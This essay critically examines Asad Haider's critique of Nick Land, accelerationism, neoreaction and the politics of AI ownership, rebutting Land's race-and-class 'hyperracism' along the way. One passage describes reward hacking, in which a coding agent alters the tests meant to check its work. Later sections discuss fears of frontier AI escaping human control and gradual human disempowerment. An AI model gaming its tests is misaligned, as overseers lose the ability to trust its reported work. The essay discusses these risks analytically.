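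Land never says in *The Dark Enlightenment* that capital is an intelligence. When he uses the word "intelligence," he usually means IQ. He comes closest to the idea when he describes markets as a source of feedback. After Greece joined the euro, for example, it could borrow at close to German interest rates, so its rates no longer signaled that the government was spending too much. This example claims only that prices carry information. The sequence ends with humans using biotechnology to turn themselves into new species, and artificial intelligence has no part in it. The link between Land's politics and AI appears in "Re-Accelerationism" instead.

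### Hyperracism and merit

Haider's main political argument is that Land's views on race and class only state openly what respectable people already imply. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Defenders of market society say that it rewards merit, so people deserve the positions they reach.
2. Neoreactionaries add that people inherit merit through their genes.
3. Anyone who puts these together will see the gaps between classes and races as a natural ranking.

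Land calls his version of the ranking "hyperracism." Haider, citing an editorial Land wrote for the Alternative Right blog, says Land believes that human "sub-species" differ in their typical abilities but cares more about class, which he calls "a strong proxy for IQ." Land foresees a "genetically self-filtering elite" that would be mostly white and Asian, and he expects space colonization to filter it further. In *The Dark Enlightenment*, he had borrowed a similar idea from Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, that classes can harden into "genetic castes" when people marry within their class.

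Hyperracism is bad science. In 2014 the journalist Nicholas Wade divided humanity into three major races and used genetics to explain the rise of the West. More than 100 population geneticists replied in an open letter that their field offered "no support" for his conjectures. Their objection applies equally to the racial part of hyperracism. Haider points out a simpler problem with the part about class. Rich parents give their children money, good schooling and useful friends as well as genes, so a family staying rich doesn't show that its genes are responsible.

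Haider rejects both premises. He claims that liberals who accept the first have no good way to avoid the conclusion, and that Land, unlike them, "admits its implications." But many people defend markets without accepting the first premise. Friedrich Hayek, whom Haider names as a founder of neoliberalism, argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that markets pay people for the value of what they provide, which may have little to do with merit. A singer born with a beautiful voice can earn more than one who practices twice as hard. Hayek accepted this because of what free markets achieve overall.

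The second premise also undermines the first. Nobody earns their genes, so if ability is inherited, the rich are lucky rather than deserving. Land seems to understand this. In *The Dark Enlightenment* he says that social disadvantage reflects "sheer misfortune," perhaps overwhelmingly, and that the poor have reason to "curse the gods before themselves." He still opposes helping them, because he thinks subsidizing anything produces more of it. Haider describes hyperracism as the belief that people deserve their status, which doesn't fit this passage. Land's view there is arguably colder, since he thinks the poor are mostly blameless and should still get no help.

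Haider could reply that few people defend markets the way Hayek did. Politicians praise hard work and talent, and their listeners believe them. Someone who thinks the market rewards merit, and sees the wealth gap between black and white Americans, has to conclude either that the market doesn't reward merit or that one group has less of it. People who won't consider the first explanation will be tempted by the second. Haider gives examples of where this leads. The New Republic printed excerpts from *The Bell Curve* in 1994, Murray later extended the argument to poor whites, and Kevin Williamson of National Review wrote that their "dysfunctional, downscale communities" deserved to die.

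The British sociologist Michael Young warned of the danger in his 1958 satire *The Rise of the Meritocracy*. According to the New Statesman, the book's narrator is sure that the lower classes have accepted their place, and then dies in their uprising in 2034. The magazine finds the same faith in today's tech right, quoting the writer Richard Hanania's view that traits like intelligence and work ethic "have a strong genetic basis."

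So Haider is right about the temptation. But someone who believes in meritocracy can also explain the gap by bad schools or the lasting effects of slavery and segregation, and conclude that the country should give people a fairer start. Land's conclusion depends on the claim about genes, which doesn't follow from the idea of meritocracy.

### The engine and the brake

Haider ends by saying that neoreaction "has simply exposed the operations of the capitalist machine in the present." Land would disagree, because he thinks present-day society holds capitalism back. In *The Dark Enlightenment* he writes of "state-directed pseudo-capitalism" and argues that the ruling class is not the capitalists but the people they pay for favors. The flat-tire paragraph contains the same complaint that capitalism is held captive, and Haider quotes it without addressing the conflict with his own conclusion.

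Land's reason for saying that capitalists don't rule is poor. If a developer pays a councillor to rezone a field, Land thinks the councillor has the power, because he had something to sell. But the developer got the field rezoned. A Marxist would say this is how capitalists rule, and at the least the two share power.

Part of Haider's claim still holds. Land's account of competition and reinvestment describes a process that is happening now, even if it is being restrained. Neoreaction also shows what some wealthy people would like to do if voters couldn't stop them. Thiel, for example, has put money into floating cities. But this is only evidence of what these people want, and Haider needs more than that to show how the economy works.

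Land and Haider's side also agree that democracy and capitalism are incompatible, which most liberals would deny. Land opens the second part of *The Dark Enlightenment* with two left-wing activists, David Graeber and Marina Sitrin, and quotes Sitrin as saying, "We can't have democracy with capitalism." He thinks she is right and would give up democracy, whereas Haider wants to shut down the capitalist machine. Both have to explain why so many countries have had both elections and private companies for generations, while continually debating taxes.

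### Land's readers since 2017

The Point once described Land as neoreaction's "guru," less prolific than Yarvin but more charismatic. His audience has since grown well beyond the movement. According to e-flux, the November 2024 election brought neoreaction into the White House through Vice President J. D. Vance, who has close ties to Yarvin and Thiel. The investor Marc Andreessen, who had a senior role in Trump's transition, has named Land one of the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, although d'Ancona notes that Land would deny being an optimist.

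In October 2025 Andreessen's firm released a podcast, *Monitoring the Situation #3* (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), that went from home batteries and the electricity grid to "Silicon Valley's favorite Dark Enlightenment philosopher." The same month Conrad Flynn, who researches the occult, told Tucker Carlson's audience that the AI industry was building demons and that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley." Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* describes Land as "almost a mythic figure" there.

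It is hard to say how much influence this amounts to. When Compact asked Land about it, he said he had "no idea" and wasn't in regular contact with anyone in the industry. An investor's list and a few podcasts show that people there have heard of him, but not that he has changed how anyone builds machines. Some coverage has also been selective. Spike Art Magazine complains that Tablet, a Jewish magazine, didn't mention Land's antisemitism when it called him the most important name in Silicon Valley that readers had never heard of.

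More careful study has come slowly. Lê wrote most of his book on Land in 2017 and 2018, around the time of Haider's essay, but The Paris End reported on its launch in May 2026.

Land once attacked capital for keeping laborers behind a border, but D'Ancona reports that Land now thinks a Democratic victory in 2028 would be "an utter catastrophe" because of the immigration that would follow. He had spent years telling neoreactionaries to give up on politics, but Trump's election brought people much like them close to power. Land told Compact that "this isn't the near future that I was seeing" and that the result had sent him back to the drawing board.

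## Haider's alternative: who owns and builds the machines

Near the end of his essay in Viewpoint Magazine, Haider turns from what future machines might do to a question he finds more urgent: "who owns the existing machines, here and now, and who builds them?" His reasons are spread over the last third of the essay. Machines that learn take on the values of their makers, he argues, and the people who make and own them are few, rich and moving to the right. Technology developed under capitalism reflects capitalist relations, so it isn't a neutral tool. Images of monsters and killer robots make people afraid of the wrong thing by hiding the conflict between owners and workers.

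### Whose values

Haider first claims that the desires of a machine's creators, "conscious and unconscious," always get into the machine. The claim rests on machine learning, in which engineers give a program examples instead of rules. Google's Deep Dream, for instance, uses a network trained to recognize faces and pets. It matches familiar patterns in any picture, so it finds eyes and dogs everywhere. But the network finds dogs because its training pictures had dogs in them, which is poor evidence of what anyone at Google desired.

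His main example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, counts against him because Tay picked up its values from strangers who wanted to embarrass its makers. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, to imitate a teenage girl who made small talk and repeated memes. By the afternoon, with encouragement from users of the forum 4chan, it was posting Holocaust denial. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours.

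Biased data needn't reflect a programmer's values either. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 1,000 residents, 100 of whom carry drugs. The police search twice as often in the first, so they arrest 20 people there and 10 in the second. A program trained on the arrests will rate residents of the first neighborhood as twice as risky, even if its programmer opposes that kind of policing. Haider could answer that somebody decided arrests were a good enough measure, and that a company sold the program. This is a better argument than the one he makes, because it holds people responsible for their decisions without claiming that the machine reflects their values.

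Haider is on firmer ground with the researcher Heather Roff's observation that designers give military robots male bodies and assistants like Siri female voices. Here people really did build their assumptions in. (One of the examples, the Navy's SAFFiR, is a robot for fighting fires on ships, though Haider calls it a grenade launcher.)

AI-risk researchers worry about nearly the opposite problem, that a machine won't take on its makers' values even when they try hard to instill them. Haider partly admits this when he says that a program, like a child, will be "prone to disobey." The literary scholar Darko Suvin shares Haider's politics and, in *I Am Afraid of AI* (2024), calls the idea of a superior machine intelligence silly, but he also quotes Norbert Wiener's warning that complex machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers." A current example is reward hacking,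 in which an AI gets credit for a task by cheating, as when a coding agent alters the tests meant to check its work.

Making a company more diverse wouldn't by itself solve that problem. But solving it could make Haider's problem worse, since a perfectly obedient machine would do whatever its owner wanted.

### Owners and programmers

Haider has good evidence that the owners are few and rich. He cites Oxfam's finding that eight men, including Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg, owned as much wealth as half the world's population. The cost of AI has since strengthened this part of his argument. Suvin points out that only major corporations and states can afford to run the largest models at scale, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing.

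The evidence that they were moving right is weaker. Haider mentions that donations from Silicon Valley's political action committees shifted toward Republicans in 2016, and that Thiel and Elon Musk took roles under Trump. He says that the community that builds and operates the machines, "from titans like Peter Thiel to cult figures like Curtis Yarvin," has an openly totalitarian tendency. But Yarvin's company, Urbit, was trying to build an alternative internet, not a learning machine, and most of the people who write the code don't own the companies. *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?* says that tech employees leaned about ten to one Democratic. If that is right, and programs absorbed their programmers' values, Silicon Valley's machines should have been drifting left.

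The owners' politics matter only if they affect the machines in some other way. Haider's example is Palantir, Thiel's company, which makes data-mining software for American intelligence agencies. Thiel's opinions can influence what the company builds and which customers it accepts without being in the code.

### Left accelerationism and the "real barrier"

Haider's question about ownership is also a reply to the left accelerationists Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, who want to keep capitalism's machines but change what people use them for. In *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), published on the website Critical Legal Thinking, they complain that Land confuses speed with acceleration. Capitalism moves fast, they say, but only in the directions that profit allows. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes expected his grandchildren's generation to work three hours a day, but work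 has instead spread into the rest of life. Williams and Srnicek conclude that capitalism "has begun to constrain the productive forces of technology," or at least to direct them toward needlessly narrow ends.

Their remedy is to take over the existing systems of production, finance and logistics and reprogram them. They admire Cybersyn, a project in Salvador Allende's Chile. Williams writes elsewhere that it linked telex machines across the country to a single mainframe to help manage the economy. They admit that Cybersyn failed, and attribute the failure to the political and technological limits its designers faced.

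Haider describes Williams and Srnicek's proposal as applying capitalism's productive forces to "a social democratic program," which understates it. They think the conditions that made postwar social democracy possible no longer exist, and they call for post-capitalist economic planning.

Haider connects their view, by way of Deleuze and Guattari, with Marx's remark that "the real barrier of capitalist production is capital itself." The remark comes from a discussion of falling profits in *Capital Vol. III Part III*. Marx divides capital into *c*, the money spent on machinery and materials, and *v*, the money spent on wages. He holds that profit comes from labor that workers do beyond what their wages cover, which he calls surplus value, *s*. The rate of profit is then:

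*s* / (*c* + *v*)

Suppose workers always produce as much surplus value as they receive in wages. If a firm spends 50 on machinery and 50 on wages, the surplus is 50 and the rate of profit is 50 percent. If competition leads the firm to mechanize until it spends 75 on machinery and 25 on wages, the surplus falls to 25 and the rate to 25 percent. Total profit can still grow. In Marx's example, a capital of 1,000 earns 500 at the old rate, while a capital of 4,000 earns 1,000 at the new one.

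Many economists reject this law, because higher productivity also makes machines cheaper and can raise the surplus. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that, in a standard model with unchanged real wages, cost-cutting techniques can't lower the general rate of profit. But Marx's claim about the "real barrier" can hold without the law. He argues more broadly that capitalist production exists to increase capital, and that this aim conflicts with the productive powers capitalism develops. For example, a drug company may know how to make a medicine for a disease that mainly affects very poor people but never produce it, because the patients can't pay.

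Land can find support in the same passage, where Marx writes that capital's methods drive toward "production as an end in itself." This is close to what excites Land about capitalism. Land emphasizes the drive and plays down the barrier, while Williams and Srnicek want to remove the barrier and keep the productive power.

Haider partly agrees with Williams and Srnicek. He says it is "undeniably true" that, as they wrote in 2013, the only thing still developing was "marginally better consumer gadgetry." That claim is odd in an essay that begins with a breakthrough in machine translation. Williams and Srnicek had also weakened it by warning, in the same manifesto, that machines were starting to automate intellectual work. By 2026, according to an article on CuencaHighLife, an OpenAI evaluator was reporting that the company's models beat human professionals more than 80 percent of the time on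 a test of professional work. Capitalism may well direct technology toward narrow ends, but the claim that it no longer produces much technology is implausible.

Haider questions whether anyone can simply repurpose the machines. He quotes the writer Jason Smith, who says that "patterns of technological development increasingly reflect capitalist value-relations." If that's right, Haider says, accelerating those patterns may bring mass unemployment and ecological catastrophe instead of luxury and emancipation.

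Suppose a supermarket chain buys scheduling software that breaks up its cashiers' shifts to match the flow of customers. The chain saves $2 million a year, but on Monday the cashiers don't know whether they'll be working on Thursday. If the cashiers took over the company, they would own the software, but it would still be designed to break up their shifts. They could rewrite it to give people regular hours, which is roughly what Williams and Srnicek have in mind. Williams and Srnicek already accept that existing platforms are "biased towards capitalist social relations," so the disagreement is partly about how much the machines need to change. Some machines can't be changed much, such as a coal-fired power station, which produces the same smoke whoever owns it.

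Other critics on the left go further than Haider. According to the abstract of *Critique of Accelerationism*, the Italian theorist Franco Berardi thinks acceleration only makes capital stronger, and recommends ironic detachment, art and "therapy."

An Oxford University Press blog post (2017) gives the usual Marxist account, in which competition forces firms to copy better methods, as it forced Ben, the bolt maker, to copy Ada. The philosopher Tony Smith (2010) concludes that technology under capitalism is primarily a means of increasing capital, and serves human ends only partially and precariously. This fits badly with Haider's worry about programmers' values, because even a supermarket run by kind people would face pressure to buy the scheduling software. If Haider accepts Smith's point, hiring different programmers or replacing Thiel with a Democrat won't change much, and he should focus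 mainly on ownership and competition.

### The Shoggoth

Haider takes his point about monsters from Noys, who in *Malign Velocities* compares Land's picture of capitalism to a Shoggoth. In H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, Shoggoths are shapeless creatures that an ancient race, the Old Ones, bred for heavy labor. They lift the stones for the Old Ones' cities, grow more intelligent, and eventually rebel. The Old Ones fight a war to enslave them again.

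Noys says that accelerationists admire the creature's liquid, overwhelming power and forget that it is a slave. He calls this "a forgetting of class struggle (even in dubious fictional form)." He thinks the same forgetting occurs when people describe capitalism as a monster bearing down on humanity. That description leaves out the workers who make the goods, along with any reason to think they might refuse to make them. According to the description of the book's second edition, Noys reads accelerationism as a symptom of the misery of labor under capitalism.

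The charge can be checked against an undated blog post by Land. He quotes Lovecraft at length, including the line about "ideal slaves to perform the heavy work of the community" and the passages about the rebellion, so he hasn't hidden the slavery. But his own comment describes the Shoggoth story as one of "autonomizing technology" trying to escape its users, whereas Noys sees a workers' revolt. Noys is right that Land's interpretation leaves this out, although the story supports Land's reading too. Lovecraft's Shoggoths are manufactured, and they develop a will that "echoed the will of the Old Ones without always obeying it," which could also describe what AI-risk researchers fear.

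Noys (2025) has not changed his view. In the new edition's preface, in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, he complains that accelerationists turn technology "from a social reality into a mythic force" and so lose sight of who controls it. He now also has AI and large language models in mind.

### Asilomar

Haider cites a conference on AI at Asilomar, California, as evidence that the experts were starting to agree with him. He calls the conference a literal assembly of Land's Human Security System. He says that in an opening speech, the MIT economist Andrew McAfee "dismissed" what McAfee called "Terminator scenarios" and talked about jobs instead.

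Haider gets several details wrong. He dates the conference to February, but the organizer's schedule, published in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), has it running from January 5 to 8. The schedule also doesn't list McAfee among the opening speakers. It puts McAfee in a Friday afternoon session on the economy, on a panel with the economist Jeffrey Sachs, Google's Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman. Haider's source was a Wired article, partly reposted in *Singularity Attacks!* (Metz, 2017). The article places the remark on "the first day," which Haider may have taken to mean the opening.

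McAfee actually said, "I am less concerned with Terminator scenarios." He was ranking his worries and didn't argue that the scenarios were impossible. He added that, on current trends, "people are going to rise up well before the machines do." His data showed that the creation of middle-class jobs had dropped sharply since the 1980s, and that most new jobs were either very badly or very well paid. Haider reports all this but omits McAfee's view that better education, research and entrepreneurship could reverse the trend. Afterward several AI researchers told McAfee that he was underestimating how fast things would change. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, would have been a better source for Haider, since Metz quotes him calling discussions of superintelligence "a distraction from what's real."

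Worries about killer robots and worries about society overlapped at the conference. Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were among the speakers at an afternoon session on superintelligence. Roff spoke the next morning, as did Kate Crawford, whom Haider quotes on AI's "white guy problem." Haider could have made more of the funding, because Musk, an owner of the machines, helped sponsor the discussion of their dangers.

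"Human Security System" is a strange name for the meeting at Asilomar. Rios (2025), in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!*, explains that in Land's early work the term covers human resistance to everything that comes from outside, and that the system always seeks balance. The Awl describes it as protection against an inhuman and chaotic universe. The executives at Asilomar were building AI as fast as they could and hoped to keep it under control. Haider fits Land's definition better than they do, since he wants to stop the machine altogether.

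### Later dangers

Haider's conclusion begins, "Forget time-traveling killer robots or ancient beasts." But a present harm doesn't rule out a future one. Haider could reply that he is talking about priorities, and that the people with money to spend on AI's dangers were spending it on the wrong ones. That's a reasonable position, but he doesn't attempt the comparison needed to defend it: how likely each danger is, how soon it might arrive and what anyone can do about it.

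Haider could more easily separate existing machines from imagined ones in 2017 than he could now, when the companies that own existing machines worry about losing control of them. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that Anthropic's leaders fear that their own systems could break cybersecurity and that frontier AI could escape human control. It also objects, much as Haider does, that these technical fears aren't necessarily about AI's effects on social relations.

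McAfee's forecast about jobs is holding up only in part. In early 2026 the payments company Block laid off nearly half its employees, and according to CuencaHighLife its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, cited AI coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. One layoff doesn't establish a national trend, and executives may prefer crediting new technology to admitting they hired too many people. But coding was among the well-paid work that was growing in McAfee's figures. If agents can do it, the damage won't stop at the middle class, and the researchers who warned him at Asilomar were closer to being right.

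### Shutting down the machine

Haider ends by saying that "the rest of us" must shut down the capitalist machine. This sounds like Land, who thinks capital runs itself and people are its parts. Marx used similar language when he wrote that market conditions take on the form of a natural law and become "ever more uncontrollable." But Haider borrows Land's image without his theory, since he describes the political class as "dedicated to keeping the machine running," and a machine that ran itself wouldn't need their dedication.

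Haider's proposal to switch the machine off is hard to reconcile with his earlier question about who owns the machines, which suggests giving them to new owners who would keep them running. He presumably means that people should end the system of ownership and keep some of the equipment, but he doesn't say which equipment or how they would do it.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar argument in a December 2017 BuzzFeed News essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. Chiang starts from Musk's example of an AI told to pick strawberries that ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. He observes that technology companies already behave like this, pursuing growth whatever the harm to everyone else, and suggests that their leaders imagine superintelligence as a version of their own businesses. Haider says the fear of AI distracts people from capitalism,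 whereas Chiang says people who fear AI are describing capitalism without realizing it. Chiang may be right about where the fear comes from, but people can reach a true belief by projecting, as a thief might when he assumes that his new partner will rob him.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, combines Haider's interest in economic power with the AI-risk researchers' conclusion. They argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, people lose the influence that came with being needed, even if no machine rebels. If Ada lets an AI run her bolt factory and her costs fall, Ben will have to do the same, and whichever of them insists on checking every decision will be slower.

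This is a problem for Haider, because Ada and Ben are owners. They would keep their shares for a while, but they would understand less and less of what their companies were doing, and neither could safely take back control alone. Public ownership of the factories might help if it ended the competition between them, but it wouldn't end competition between countries. A government that needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their labor would also have less reason to listen to them.
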